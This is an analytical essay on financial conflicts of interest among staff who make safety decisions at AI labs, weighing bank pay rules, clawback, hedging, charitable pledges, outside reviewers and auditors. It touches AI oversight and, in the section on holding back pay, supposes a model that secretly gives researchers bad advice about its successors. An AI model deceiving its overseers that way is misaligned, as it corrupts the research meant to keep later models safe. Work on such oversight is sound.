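The first bank rule would bar an AI lab from giving safety decision-makers stock, options or any bonus linked to revenue, the share price or a launch. It would also bar OpenAI from reserving the right to change its Head of Preparedness's pay in response to company results, as it does in its advertisement for the job.

An evaluator could still earn a bonus for doing her own job well, as a bank's control staff can, but the company would need to choose the objectives carefully. A bonus for finishing every assessment before the planned launch rewards rushing, even though it sounds like part of the job. If the company pays for each problem she finds, she will report trivial ones. A bonus for tests that an outsider can repeat with the same result is better, although it does not reward good judgment on questions that no test can settle. A fixed salary is probably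 safest for work on those questions.

The UK rule also requires control staff to be independent of the units they oversee. If the rule were applied strictly to Anthropic, Kaplan could not be both RSO and chief science officer, and the company might lose an RSO who understands the models unusually well.

Another rule would have a committee of directors without equity set the RSO's pay and approve the evaluation team's pay, so that nobody who wants the launch makes those decisions. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) could choose the committee's members, since the trustees can already elect a majority of the board. The arrangement would fail if the committee simply accepted managers' ratings of these staff, so it would need to hear from people who use the evaluators' work but don't depend on the launch, such as outside reviewers. Managers would still control promotions, interesting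 projects and references.

A lab would also have to decide how long someone can do the work before the rules apply. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Remuneration Reform* (2025) exempts people from some requirements if they have held a covered role for less than three months. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, so under a similar exemption, a researcher on loan from another team could help write most of a report and return to that team without being subject to those requirements. A rule for AI labs should apply to anyone who works on a finding, even for a week.

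### Holding back part of the pay

Banks must also defer part of a bonus, so they can reduce it if problems appear later. A banker covered by the UK's 2025 rules waits at least four years for the last of the deferred money. The bank holds back 40% of the first £660,000 of a bonus and 60% of anything above that, so it would hold back £468,000 of a £1 million bonus.

The regulator chose four years partly because it found that about 70% of adverse outcomes came to light within four years of the decisions that caused them, but less than half did so within three. Until 2025, some senior managers had to wait seven years. The Prudential Regulation Authority shortened the period partly to help British banks compete for staff, and accepted that more problems might emerge after managers had received the money.

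No AI lab has a comparable record of past safety findings and their results. People might discover within a week that a test of whether a model deletes customers' files was careless, but a model that secretly gave researchers bad advice about its successors might do damage that nobody traced for years, if at all. A lab could start with four years, which would be a guess, and adjust the period as it learned how long mistakes take to surface.

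Suppose a lab pays its evaluator $600,000 a year in cash on top of her salary, in place of stock. It defers 40% of each payment, or $240,000, and releases it in equal parts over the next four years. Once the scheme has run for several years, the company owes her $600,000 just after each new award ($240,000 from the latest year, plus $180,000, $120,000 and $60,000 from earlier ones). If the company went bankrupt, she could lose most of it. A finding that threatened the company's survival would therefore also threaten her deferred pay, even though she owns no stock.

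The lab could solve this by paying the money into an outside trust that its creditors cannot touch. It should also pay her on schedule if she resigns, because otherwise the deferred cash would tie her to the job just as unvested stock does. UK regulators consider it good practice to put a larger proportion of deferred pay into instruments such as shares, because these respond more to the firm's performance, but doing this for an AI evaluator would bring back the conflict of interest.

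Deferring pay also gives the company a way to retaliate against staff. British regulators expect a bank to freeze payments to anyone under an investigation that could lead to a cut in pay. An AI lab with this power could open an inquiry into an evaluator who had annoyed its executives and leave her waiting for $600,000 in deferred pay. A deadline for the inquiry and a decision-maker outside management would limit this risk.

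### Taking pay back after a false finding

Malus reduces a bonus that a bank has awarded but not yet paid, and clawback recovers one that it has paid. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Clawback* (2014) describes both as ways to adjust past awards in light of later information about risks, including evidence of poor risk management. *Bank of England finalises bonus clawback, proposes new rules for individuals* lists the triggers for clawback as reasonable evidence of misbehaviour or material error, or a material failure of risk management. Markets Media's *U.K. Authorities Issue Remuneration Rules* reports that the 2015 rules allowed clawback for seven years after an award, or up to ten for senior managers if an inquiry had begun.

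US securities law has a narrower version, which is a closer model for a false safety finding because it applies when a published document was false. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, if misconduct leads a company to correct its published accounts, the chief executive and chief financial officer must repay any bonus or stock pay they received in the 12 months after the false accounts came out, plus any profit from selling company shares in that time. A rule the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2022 requires listed companies to recover excess incentive pay from executives after a correction even if nobody did anything wrong.

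An AI lab could adapt the 2002 law to cover published risk findings. If the company has to correct a finding because someone knowingly or recklessly misstated or left out evidence, the chief executive and the RSO would repay their incentive pay and share-sale profits from the 12 months after the finding was published. Other employees would repay only if they took part in the misconduct.

For Anthropic's founders, the rule would be a much stronger incentive than any change to their annual pay. Each sold about $280 million of stock in November 2026, three months after the company published its August Risk Report. Under the rule, Amodei and Kaplan could have lost nearly all of that money if the report had been dishonest. The rule would not affect the far larger holdings they kept, but it would stop them from cashing out on the basis of a report they knew to be false.

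Deciding whether a past safety finding was wrong would be much harder than deciding whether a company misstated its sales. An accountant can check reported sales against invoices and bank records, and detailed standards define what counts as a sale. An outside auditor can refuse to approve the accounts, and the SEC can take the company to court. Safety findings have few agreed standards, and much of the evidence belongs to the company under investigation.

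The evaluator METR concluded, for example, that the August report had understated how fast AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. Under a rule that applied regardless of fault, like the SEC's 2022 rule, Amodei and Kaplan might each have had to repay hundreds of millions of dollars over an estimate on which competent people could disagree. If the rule required misconduct, they would owe nothing unless somebody proved that the company had misused the evidence. Neither rule would apply until somebody had the authority to declare the report wrong. Under Anthropic's RSP, the RSO decides questions of interpretation, so he would be ruling on his own repayment.

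Bank regulators have not fully settled which incidents require a review of who was to blame. When two respondents asked the Prudential Regulation Authority whether every adverse outcome required one, it answered that each firm could decide how serious an incident had to be. The regulator can inspect a bank's records and punish it for abusing this freedom, but an AI lab with the same freedom could decide that none of its mistakes were serious enough to review.

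Later events won't settle the question either. If an evaluator puts the chance of disaster at 1% and a disaster happens, her estimate may still have been right. If she says 1% when the true figure is 5%, she will usually seem to have been right. Even after 20 such releases, there is about a 36% chance that no disaster has happened and her record looks perfect. A clawback triggered only by disasters would therefore punish some careful evaluators and miss many careless ones.

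A workable rule would therefore judge a finding by the evidence available at the time. An investigator can establish whether an evaluator skipped a required test, deleted a bad result or told the board that a safeguard was running when she knew it was off. Such a rule would deter deliberate falsehood but do little about sincere bias. An evaluator who sincerely convinced herself of the convenient reading of a borderline score would keep her money, and it is hard to see how a fair rule could take it away.

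The threat of a clawback could also stop people from correcting their mistakes. Suppose an evaluator discovers in October that she carelessly left out an important result in March. If a correction would cost her $240,000 in deferred pay, she has a new reason to say nothing, and her superiors may have a much stronger one. The rule should let people keep their pay when they promptly report their own errors, unless they deceived someone on purpose.

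Clawbacks can also make evaluators too cautious. If a lab claws back pay for false all-clears but never for false alarms, a nervous evaluator can protect herself by calling every model dangerous, and the company might then learn to ignore her. Punishing false alarms too would balance the incentives in theory, but if a model is never released, the lab can't see whether it would have been safe in use. This is another reason why clawbacks should punish dishonesty rather than error.

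### Prizes and windfall equity

A lab could reward evaluators who turn out to be right instead of taking money back from those who are wrong. One participant in the 2024 thread proposed paying evaluators nothing until somebody had credibly proved them correct, and then giving them a huge prize. Someone pointed out in reply that this would exclude competent people with no other income. Those who took the job might be short of money, and so easier to influence, or might be paid by someone whose aims conflicted with the company's.

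A prize would also have to reward both correct warnings and correct all-clears, or evaluators would gain only by finding danger. Either judgment would be hard to prove correct. If the company accepts a warning and fixes the model, for example, the disaster never happens, and nobody can be certain that it would have.

Another participant suggested giving all technical and policy staff, not just evaluators, "windfall equity", which would pay out only if the company or the world produced AI that was safely and massively improving the world. This would address a weakness of ordinary stock, which can reward shareholders for a product that harms people who will never be able to sue. Holders of windfall equity would get nothing if AI went badly for everyone else.

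An evaluator's incentives depend heavily on whether her payment is tied to her own company's success or to a good outcome for the world. Suppose she has been promised $10 million if AI turns out well, and delaying her company's next model would raise the chance of a good outcome for the world by one percentage point but lower the chance that her own company produces it by five points. If any developer's success triggers the payment, the delay raises its expected value by $100,000. If only her own company's success counts, the delay lowers the expected value by $500,000, and windfall equity gives her the same reason to race as ordinary stock.

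Even the better version would only weakly affect most decisions. One evaluator's finding about one model will rarely change humanity's prospects by as much as a percentage point, and she might wait decades for the money. In the worst outcomes, losing the money would not affect her because she would be dead. The promise would also be worth little if the company could go bankrupt before paying, so someone would have to put the money in a trust.

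Somebody would also have to decide whether AI had safely improved the world. If AI cured several major diseases but left a third of workers without jobs, reasonable people could disagree about whether the condition had been met. Company directors with windfall equity would be poor judges, and so would staff who had waited twenty years for the payment. A contract could instead name a measurable target, such as a rise in life expectancy, but an AI system could help the world reach that target and still be dangerous. Windfall equity might work as a supplement to cash for people who already care about the long-term outcome, but it could not replace a salary, and it would give an evaluator very little guidance about whether to approve a particular model.

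## Selling, hedging or giving away the stock

Even if Anthropic paid Jared Kaplan, its Responsible Scaling Officer, only in cash from now on, he would still own about $20 billion of its stock. To remove that financial interest, he would have to sell the stock, give it away, or find an investment that gains when the shares fall.

### Rules for US federal officials

People who join the US government often own shares in companies that their decisions will affect. A criminal law, 18 U.S.C. § 208, forbids executive-branch employees to take part "personally and substantially" in a particular matter that will affect their own finances or those of certain people close to them (Office of Government Ethics, *18 U.S.C. § 208*, 1994). An employee who takes part commits an offence even if the decision was right.

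An official with such an interest can sell the stock or step aside from matters that affect it (recusal). The agency can also grant a waiver if the interest is too small to be likely to affect the official's work. In matters about a specific company, regulations generally exempt holdings of up to $15,000 in listed stock. The evaluator's $3 million in her employer's stock is 200 times that limit.

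Recusal works when the conflict affects only part of a job. A Pentagon official who owns Boeing stock can leave Boeing's contracts to a colleague and handle everyone else's. But Kaplan would have to step aside from almost every important safety decision at Anthropic, because those decisions concern a company he partly owns. Whoever replaced him would probably own stock too, so a lab can use recusal only if it has somebody without equity ready to take over.

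Section 208 treats stock owned by a spouse or minor child like the official's own. A lab would need a similar rule, since couples sometimes work at the same company. If the evaluator sold all her shares but her husband kept $5 million worth of his, their household would still lose $500,000 if the share price fell 10%.

Selling is the most complete remedy, but it can bring a large tax bill. Anthropic's founders paid almost nothing for their shares, so at the top federal rate of 23.8%, a founder who sold $20 billion of stock would owe about $4.8 billion. *26 U.S.C. § 1043*, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, lets a federal official with a "certificate of divestiture" postpone the tax by putting the proceeds into permitted investments, such as Treasury bonds or diversified funds, within 60 days. The purpose, according to federal rules reproduced by CustomsMobile, is to reduce the burden of required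 sales and help the government recruit good people. AI labs could make the same argument, but Congress would have to extend the provision, which covers only executive-branch and judicial officers.

An extension would help founders far more than ordinary staff. The federal rules give the example of a Commerce Department employee who must sell stock he acquired through options. His gain counts as ordinary income, and CustomsMobile shows that only capital gains qualify for the deferral. Restricted stock units (RSUs) produce ordinary income when they vest, and many employee options do when exercised. The change would therefore let Kaplan postpone billions of dollars in tax but do almost nothing for a new evaluator, and that disparity would be hard to defend in Congress.

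A new evaluator owes tax on her restricted stock units when they vest, whether or not she sells them, so selling them the same day costs her almost nothing extra. A lab could require its whole evaluation team to do this as soon as any lock-up ends. Employees who have held their shares through years of growth would give up more, and the company might have to contribute to their tax bills.

### Why a blind trust is not enough

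In a blind trust, an independent trustee takes over an official's investments and trades them without telling her what the trust holds, so she can't easily favour the companies she has invested in. But because she knows what she put in, federal rules still treat the original stock as hers until the trustee reports that it has been sold or that what remains is worth less than $1,000.

If the evaluator put $3 million of her employer's stock in a blind trust, she would still expect to lose $300,000 from a 10% fall in its price. Keeping the sale secret would only partly help, because if she thought there was an even chance that the trustee had already sold everything, she would still expect to lose $150,000. A lock-up would also stop the trustee from selling, and her unvested shares could not go into the trust.

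A trust could still keep an evaluator from holding back a finding until a particular sale had gone through, if the trustee chose the sale dates and kept them secret. That would be useful for a founder who needs years to sell a very large holding, although he would have a conflict of interest until the trustee had sold nearly all of it.

### Alex Turner's Google stock

An employee who cannot sell their stock yet might hedge by making a second investment that gains when the stock loses value. The alignment researcher Alex Turner considered this when he was about to join Google DeepMind and receive Google stock over roughly four years. He discussed it on LessWrong with Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum. Turner wanted to make decisions about deployment and research without thinking that he might earn more by taking risks with society. His first instinct was to decline the stock, but he had not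 realised how much of his pay it made up.

The simplest hedge they discussed was a short sale, in which someone borrows shares, sells them, and later buys the same number to return to the lender. Suppose the evaluator owns about 36,000 Anthropic shares, worth $3 million at $83 each, and shorts the same number.

| Share price | Change in her own stock | Result of the short sale | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
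| $74.70 | −$300,000 | +$300,000 | $0 |
| $83.00 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| $124.17 | +$1,490,000 | −$1,490,000 | $0 |

On paper, the hedge removes her financial stake in the share price, but it could leave her short of cash. When Anthropic's shares rose from $83 to $124.17 in 16 days, her broker would have demanded cash to cover the $1.49 million loss on the hedge, while her matching gain was in shares that she mostly couldn't sell. Habryka raised this danger with Turner, who might not have had the money to buy the shares back if Google's price rose a lot.

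Turner thought a pair of options would be better. He would buy the right to sell Google shares at a set price, and pay for it by selling someone the right to buy them at the same price. That would fix the price he received for the shares, but he might still face demands for cash. He also didn't know how long he would stay or how much more stock Google would give him.

A hedge can create a new conflict if the evaluator leaves before all her stock vests. If half of her $3 million in stock is unvested when she resigns, she keeps $1.5 million of stock and a $3 million bet against it. A 10% fall in the price would then earn her $150,000. An evaluator who was planning to leave could therefore profit from an alarming finding that came out after her last day. Hedging only her vested stock would avoid this, but she would still be exposed to the price of the unvested half.

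Habryka concluded that hedging unvested shares needed a custom contract, under which a buyer would pay an agreed price for each batch as it vested and the deal would end if the employee left. He guessed that people would pay about 5% for this, or $150,000 on a $3 million holding, and wondered about setting up a small fund to offer it to alignment researchers. Turner was definitely willing to pay 2%, but not to spend hours on calculations every month.

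Others doubted that the trouble was worthwhile. One reader thought the incentive was too diffuse to worry about, since Google's share price depends mostly on things like its advertising business. An executive working on safety at Google wrote that he basically never thought about the share price in his normal work, though he was very careful in public, where a blunder could hurt it. Habryka responded to such doubts by asking Turner to plan for success. Turner might one day help control a "stop button" for Google's AI research, and Habryka would be more comfortable giving that job to someone who had already hedged.

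The readers' objection has some merit at Google, where a delayed model is one problem among many, but much less at a company that sells little besides its models.

### Obstacles to hedging

Turner's contract described a company-wide "prohibition on any Google employee hedging Google stock". He thought this probably ruled out most of the workarounds. One reader took the ban to cover only hedges based on inside information, but the quoted words have no such limit. Companies give staff stock partly so that staff will gain when the company does well, so they have an obvious reason to ban hedging. A lab that wants neutral evaluators would have to exempt them from such a ban.

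The company's permission would not be enough to let everyone hedge. US securities law bars directors and senior officers of a listed company from selling its stock short, so Dario Amodei could not do it even if Anthropic's board agreed. Insider-trading law covers hedges as well as ordinary sales, so an evaluator would have to arrange her hedge when she had no important inside information. Someone who tests unreleased models all year may never get that chance. A pre-set trading plan doesn't solve this, because she would lose its legal protection if she also hedged the shares it covers. Lock-up agreements usually forbid hedging too.

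A narrowly worded ban might not cover an indirect hedge, such as a bet against a fund of technology companies. That bet would protect the evaluator reasonably well if the whole sector fell, but much less well against the effect of her own finding, which would mainly hurt the company whose stock she holds. If Anthropic made up 2% of the fund, she would need to short $150 million of it to cancel a $3 million holding, which would leave her with a $147 million bet against the other companies.

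She could also bet on a prediction market that the next model will be late. Intelligize's *Easy Prediction for 2026* reports that the gun maker Smith & Wesson bars employees from taking any position connected to the company on such markets, while OpenAI bars only trades in which inside knowledge gives an unfair advantage. An evaluator whose tests help decide the launch date would have that advantage in almost any bet on the date.

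Private companies' shares are harder still to hedge, since there is no public market in which to borrow them or trade options on them. Anthropic (2026) warned in February, when the company was private, that its bylaws voided any transfer of its stock, or of any interest in it, without the board's approval, and that "forward contracts" offered by third parties might be worthless. The rule protected investors from fraud, but it also stopped an evaluator from agreeing to sell her future shares at today's price.

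The employer could avoid most of these problems by acting as the counterparty. Turner would have preferred Google to give him a fixed dollar amount of stock at each vesting date, whatever the share price, which he could then have sold immediately. A private company could buy back an evaluator's shares on the day they vest, so she would never hold stock whose price mattered to her.

### The founders' pledge

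Anthropic's seven co-founders have each pledged to give 80% of their equity to charity, a combined $112 billion at the offering price. The pledges are not legally binding, and Canelakes reports that the prospectus calls them "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The timing and recipients are still undecided, according to *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026).

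The two founders who sign off on Anthropic's risk assessments seem to have cared about charity long before they were rich. As doctoral students, Kaplan and Amodei spent a car ride together discussing which causes could do the most good, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026).

If a founder with $20 billion of stock honors his pledge to give away 80% of it, he keeps about $4 billion. A 10% fall in the stock then costs him $400 million instead of $2 billion, and a loss of that size is unlikely to affect what he can buy. The best argument for the pledge is that it removes most of his motive to enrich himself without requiring anyone to find a buyer for $16 billion of stock. He could change his mind, but he would have to do so publicly.

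The other $1.6 billion of the loss falls on the causes he supports, so if he cares about them, he still has a reason to want a high share price. That reason may be harder to resist than greed, because he is less likely to suspect that his judgment is biased by a wish to prevent malaria than by a wish to get rich.

The donor's calculation can also favour a dangerous release. If a charity can save a life for $5,000, the lost $1.6 billion would have saved 320,000 people. If the model has a 5% chance of enabling an attack that kills 100,000, the expected death toll is 5,000. A founder who trusted this arithmetic would release the model and believe he had done the right thing. The calculation leaves out that no charity could save lives that cheaply with billions of dollars at once, and that the share price might soon recover, but someone with a motive to overlook these points may well do so.

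For the worst dangers, the same reasoning favours caution. A 0.01% chance that everyone on Earth dies amounts to about 800,000 expected deaths, which outweighs the charitable loss from a delay. A purely selfish shareholder would not find a delay worthwhile for so small a chance. A donor who takes extinction seriously is therefore a safer judge of extinction risks than an ordinary stockholder, but possibly a worse judge of smaller catastrophes.

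Giving away stock need not reduce a founder's power over the company. Sataua explains that a co-founder can give away up to 98% of the ordinary stock he held at the listing and still keep a say in the founders' special voting share. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, also found two irrevocable proxies in the prospectus exhibits that give Amodei the votes of two charities' shares.

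### Matched donations by employees

About half of Anthropic's staff take part in its equity donation programme. The company adds three shares for each share a longer-serving employee pledges, and one for each share a newer employee pledges. Canelakes cites an estimate by the news site TechCrunch that employees have pledged about $23 billion of stock, which the company would match with roughly $53 billion in shares at $95 each.

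The match multiplies what a donor's causes lose when the price falls. If she pledges one share with a 3-for-1 match, charity receives four shares, worth $332 at the offering price. Her causes lose $33.20 if the price falls 10%, compared with $8.30 without the match.

If the evaluator pledges half of her $3 million, a 10% fall has these effects:

| Pledge | Her own loss | Her causes' loss | Combined loss |
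|---|---|---|---|
| None | $300,000 | $0 | $300,000 |
| Half, no match | $150,000 | $150,000 | $300,000 |
| Half, 1-for-1 match | $150,000 | $300,000 | $450,000 |
| Half, 3-for-1 match | $150,000 | $600,000 | $750,000 |

The pledge's effect on her neutrality depends on how much she values a dollar for her causes compared with a dollar of her own. Under the 3-for-1 match, she gives up an interest in one share and gains a charitable interest in four. If she values a charitable dollar at more than 25 cents of her own money, she has more reason to protect the share price than before she pledged. The threshold is 50 cents under the 1-for-1 match and a full dollar with no match.

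When Habryka suggested that Turner donate any gains on his Google stock, Turner answered that he would still have a conflict, though a smaller one, if he wanted the charity to get the money. A generous donation match may make the conflict larger, particularly for someone who volunteers to give away half their wealth. One LessWrong reader suggested promising the gains to a "not-too-appealing cause", which would work, but few people would agree to it.

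A more practical fix would be to pay the match in dollars. If Anthropic promised the evaluator's causes $4.5 million regardless of the stock price, only the value of her own pledged shares would still depend on it. Her interest in those shares would end once the charity had received and sold them, but lock-ups will prevent many employees from giving away most of their shares until spring 2027. Some of the stock will also go into donor-advised funds, accounts from which a donor recommends grants. These funds have no annual payout requirement, and a donor whose fund holds on to the shares still has an interest in their price.

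### The Public Benefit Fund and the nonprofits

Anthropic itself has also put 846.8 million shares, or 5% of its stock, into the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, which it owns outright. The shares were worth about $70 billion at the offering price. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) suggests that the fund might make large donations to nonprofits or give money directly to groups of people, such as workers whose jobs AI disrupts. The company rules out using the fund's stock for lobbying or political giving.

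The board may add another 2% of the company for every 50% rise in the company's value above a set baseline. Canelakes writes that, according to TechCrunch, the baseline is the $83 offering price, which would put the first increase at about $124.50 a share. The stock reached $124.17 on 4 December, 33 cents below that price. At $124.50, another 2% would be worth roughly $42 billion.

A small price change could therefore affect whether a very large sum goes to the public, and an adverse safety finding could easily move the price that much. The pressure may be weaker than it sounds, because the board can decline to add stock and the exact milestones, which Anthropic has yet to publish, might require the price to stay above the threshold for months. But the directors who would approve the increase also oversee the company's safety decisions. The trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) have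 no financial stake, yet even they might hesitate over a finding that would cost good causes $42 billion.

Organisations outside the company also have an interest in its share price. Pollard describes nonprofits preparing to expand with expected donations from newly rich Anthropic employees. Pollard also cites a calculation by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that the leading American AI firms' valuations could add at least $37 billion a year in intended giving. Some of the recipients may work on AI safety. Anthropic has already given $40 million this year to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards, though this was policy spending rather than charity.

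A safety nonprofit that spends $5 million a year might be told to expect $20 million in Anthropic stock. If the stock fell 10% before the gift arrived, the nonprofit would lose $2 million, or nearly five months' spending. Even if its researchers owned no shares, they would have a reason to hope that the company's next risk report contained no bad news, and a reason not to offend the employees who had promised the stock. An ordinary conflict-of-interest form might not cover a promised donation.

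## Giving the judgment to people with no stake

A lab could let all its staff keep their stock and give the safety judgment to people who own none. Anthropic already requires this of outside reviewers. Its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) bars an organisation that reviews a Risk Report, the individual reviewers and anyone above them in the organisation from having a financial interest in Anthropic. These people also may not be related to, romantically involved with or living with anyone at Anthropic.

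The policy would disqualify an outside reviewer who owned even one share, or whose boss did. It has no such rule for Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan, who make the final determination and each held about $20 billion of stock at the offering price. Amodei's sister chairs the board that receives his reports, although the policy would bar her from reviewing them as an outsider.

One can defend the difference because an outside review is worth having mainly if the public can believe it, while executives have to run the company and know its models well. But the people who make the decision affect the public more than those who comment on it. Anthropic seems to accept this in principle. Its policy says the best long-term arrangement is probably for third parties to oversee all the leading developers and determine whether their safety arguments are adequate.

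### When Anthropic needs an outside review

A significantly redacted Risk Report needs a full external review only if it covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research. It is unclear whether the next report will need one. Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met this threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that according to documentation dated a day earlier, Claude Mythos 5.2 had not met it, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the documentation is about a single model and the announcement is about where the company's research is heading. But only the models covered by the report count, so the company could have met the threshold and still decide that no review is due. Kaplan, as Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), settles questions of interpretation. Refusing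 a review so soon after the announcement would look bad, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) could request one anyway.

Reviewers also normally receive the report after Amodei and Kaplan have approved it, within a week of when the board and the LTBT receive it. Anthropic asks reviewers to publish their comments within 30 days, so the executives could have been acting on the report for a month before the public learns that a reviewer disagrees. Anthropic hopes eventually to have reviews finished before the board sees the report.

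Reviewers may not reveal confidential information, such as a model's size or cost, but they can criticise anything else, including how the company treated them during the review. Anthropic also asks them to judge its redactions and say whether any hidden information matters to their disagreements. Readers can then learn that important evidence has been withheld.

METR's review of one section of the August report worked similarly. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's text, but METR could say that it had done so and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. These terms let METR disagree with the company in public. But the review came out more than two months after the report, and readers have to trust METR about much of the evidence.

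Anthropic's yearly outside check covers only whether the company followed its procedures, not whether its judgments were right. The policy does not extend the ban on financial interests to the people who do this check, and it does not commit Anthropic to publishing their results.

### Trustees and directors without equity

The LTBT's trustees, who have no financial stake in Anthropic, can elect most of its directors, and the founders, who hold 50.1% of the vote, largely decide who fills the other seats. The trust has two weaknesses as a financial safeguard. First, the trustees can elect a director who owns a lot of Anthropic stock, so their independence doesn't automatically extend to the board. Second, their main power, choosing directors, is poorly suited to everyday disagreements, since few trustees would replace a board because one test looked careless. Requesting an external review is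 much easier, costs the company little and doesn't require anyone to lose a job, so it may be their most useful power over an ordinary safety judgment.

OpenAI relies more on its directors. The company says the independent ones held no equity before its 2025 restructuring, but directors can have other interests in the industry. Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, co-founded Gray Swan, a startup that tests AI models for security flaws. Adam D'Angelo, who was on the committee when Kolter took over in September 2024, runs Quora, whose app Poe sells access to models from OpenAI and its rivals. These businesses could give both men a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI, though not a reason to want a higher OpenAI share price.

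The legal scholar Gad Weiss doubts that disinterested people can do much with formal power alone. His 2026 law-review article, *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, examines companies that give control to outsiders who are supposed to put the public first. He argues that investors, business partners and founders keep informal control because the company needs their money, computing power or knowledge. Even outsiders who want exactly what the public wants may give in if the company would otherwise fail. OpenAI's directors were in roughly this position in November 2023, when the staff threatened to leave. Anthropic's trustees may be better placed now that the company has raised $81 billion, because no single investor can cut off its funding, but it still needs its suppliers' chips and its employees' skills.

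As a compromise, OpenAI once capped how much investors and employees could earn from their equity. Weiss is sceptical of this too. Large technology companies that invest in AI startups often care more about early access to new technology than about the return on their shares, and a cap doesn't change that. He also argues that people with capped profits become more cautious with money. They have less to gain from the company's future, so they may oppose spending now on stricter safety standards whose benefits would come later.

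### Saunders's minimum rule

William Saunders, who worked at OpenAI for three years, proposed a more modest requirement in *Principles for the AGI Race*. He wrote that a company facing a decision with some risk of disaster should, at minimum, involve people without a conflict of interest, rather than leave the decision entirely to people with "vast amounts of money and/or power at stake".

Saunders began thinking about this while OpenAI was drafting its Preparedness Framework. The first draft did not say whether the company would release a model it knew was in the most dangerous category, "Critical", which included systems that could endanger humanity. A senior executive asked Saunders, in effect, whether he couldn't imagine wanting to release such a model. He and several colleagues argued that OpenAI should promise not to release one unless it could first reduce the risk, and OpenAI made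 that promise. But the chief executive still had the main say in whether a model was safe enough, and could overrule the Safety Advisory Group. It was unclear whether anyone outside the company would take part in the decision.

Saunders's rule covers power as well as money, so it would not count Sam Altman as disinterested merely because he owned no equity. Saunders also thinks people who have spent years building something and making it safe can't be trusted to think critically about how it might go wrong. That would rule out most of a lab's safety staff, even if the lab paid them only in cash.

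The rule's weak point is the word "involve". Suppose Anthropic gave the LTBT's nominee a vote alongside Amodei and Kaplan. If two votes were enough to approve a release, the executives could outvote her, though only on the record. If the decision had to be unanimous, she could block any release, including a safe one she had misunderstood.

A middle course would let her delay a release for 30 days and force the full board to vote on it. The delay would give an outside reviewer time to report before the vote. But it would also be expensive. Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial", so someone who used this power at every release would soon lose it. She would probably have to save it for the few cases where the evidence was worrying but incomplete.

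### What insiders know

Weiss distinguishes two causes of bad safety decisions. Managers may put something else ahead of safety, which he calls a conflict problem, or they may fail to notice a danger, which is a competence problem. Replacing insiders with outsiders helps with the conflict problem but may make the competence problem worse, because outside directors usually know less about the product than the people who built it.

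An example with invented percentages shows how the two problems trade off. Suppose a model is dangerous. An insider with stock has a 90% chance of noticing, but if she notices, she reports it only 60% of the time, so she reports the danger in 54% of cases. An outsider who has a 60% chance of noticing and always reports it does slightly better, though he would do slightly worse if his chance of noticing were 50%.

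An insider and an outsider do much better together than either does alone. If either can raise the alarm and they make their mistakes independently, they catch about 82% of dangerous models. They also raise more false alarms. If each wrongly objects to one safe model in ten, at least one of them objects to 19% of safe models. In practice they probably catch fewer than 82% of dangerous models, because the outsider sees mostly what insiders show him. If insiders leave out the worrying results, he is likely to miss the same dangers that they chose not to report.

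The best argument for giving outsiders plenty of access is that they need it to challenge a lab's conclusions. METR was able to challenge Anthropic's conclusion about automated research because it had a private version of the Risk Report and extensive other data. A reviewer with only the public version could hardly have done so. Anthropic has gone further by working with embedded evaluators, who have access much like an employee's. Amodei wants legislation to require them, along with testing and auditing.

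An embedded evaluator may lose some independence as she learns more about the lab. She works alongside the people she is checking, and after a year some of them may be her friends. One Anthropic employee thought that friends and colleagues distorted his views far more than his equity did, and formally being an outsider would not protect an evaluator from that. A lab could limit the problem by replacing evaluators after a year or two and having someone who has never worked inside the lab write the final opinion. The drawback is that each new evaluator needs some months to learn how the lab works.

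### Auditors under the White House Accord

In September 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checking:

- The company sets up controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended.
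- An internal team checks that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people.

The companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The companies' commitment to the board committee is weaker still. They "will aim" to have it meet by 31 January 2027, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

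Much depends on what "independent" means. In describing the two-page accord, Mascellino mentions no test of independence, such as a ban on owning the company's shares. The usual American standard for directors, set by stock-exchange rules, mainly concerns independence from management, so a director can own many shares and still qualify. A board committee could meet that standard even if every member stood to lose millions from an adverse finding.

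The companies also choose their own auditors, and they announced the deadline only four weeks in advance. A company in a hurry will probably turn to a firm it already works with. That firm will know the systems, which is useful, but it may also have other contracts to protect.

### The Illinois audits

Illinois has a stricter law. Starting in January 2028, large developers of the most advanced models must hire an independent auditor every year. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, so an auditor can't own the developer's stock. The developer may pay for the audit, but the payment can't depend on the result.

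The auditor must also have shown competence, and must employ or contract with people who understand the safety of advanced models. It may be hard to find anybody who meets both requirements. Bramwell (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, complains that the law describes a profession that does not exist. Accounting firms know how to audit but have few AI safety experts, and many of the experts have worked for the developers and may still hold their stock. The first audits come about a year and a half after the signing of the law, so some firms may have time to hire and train people.

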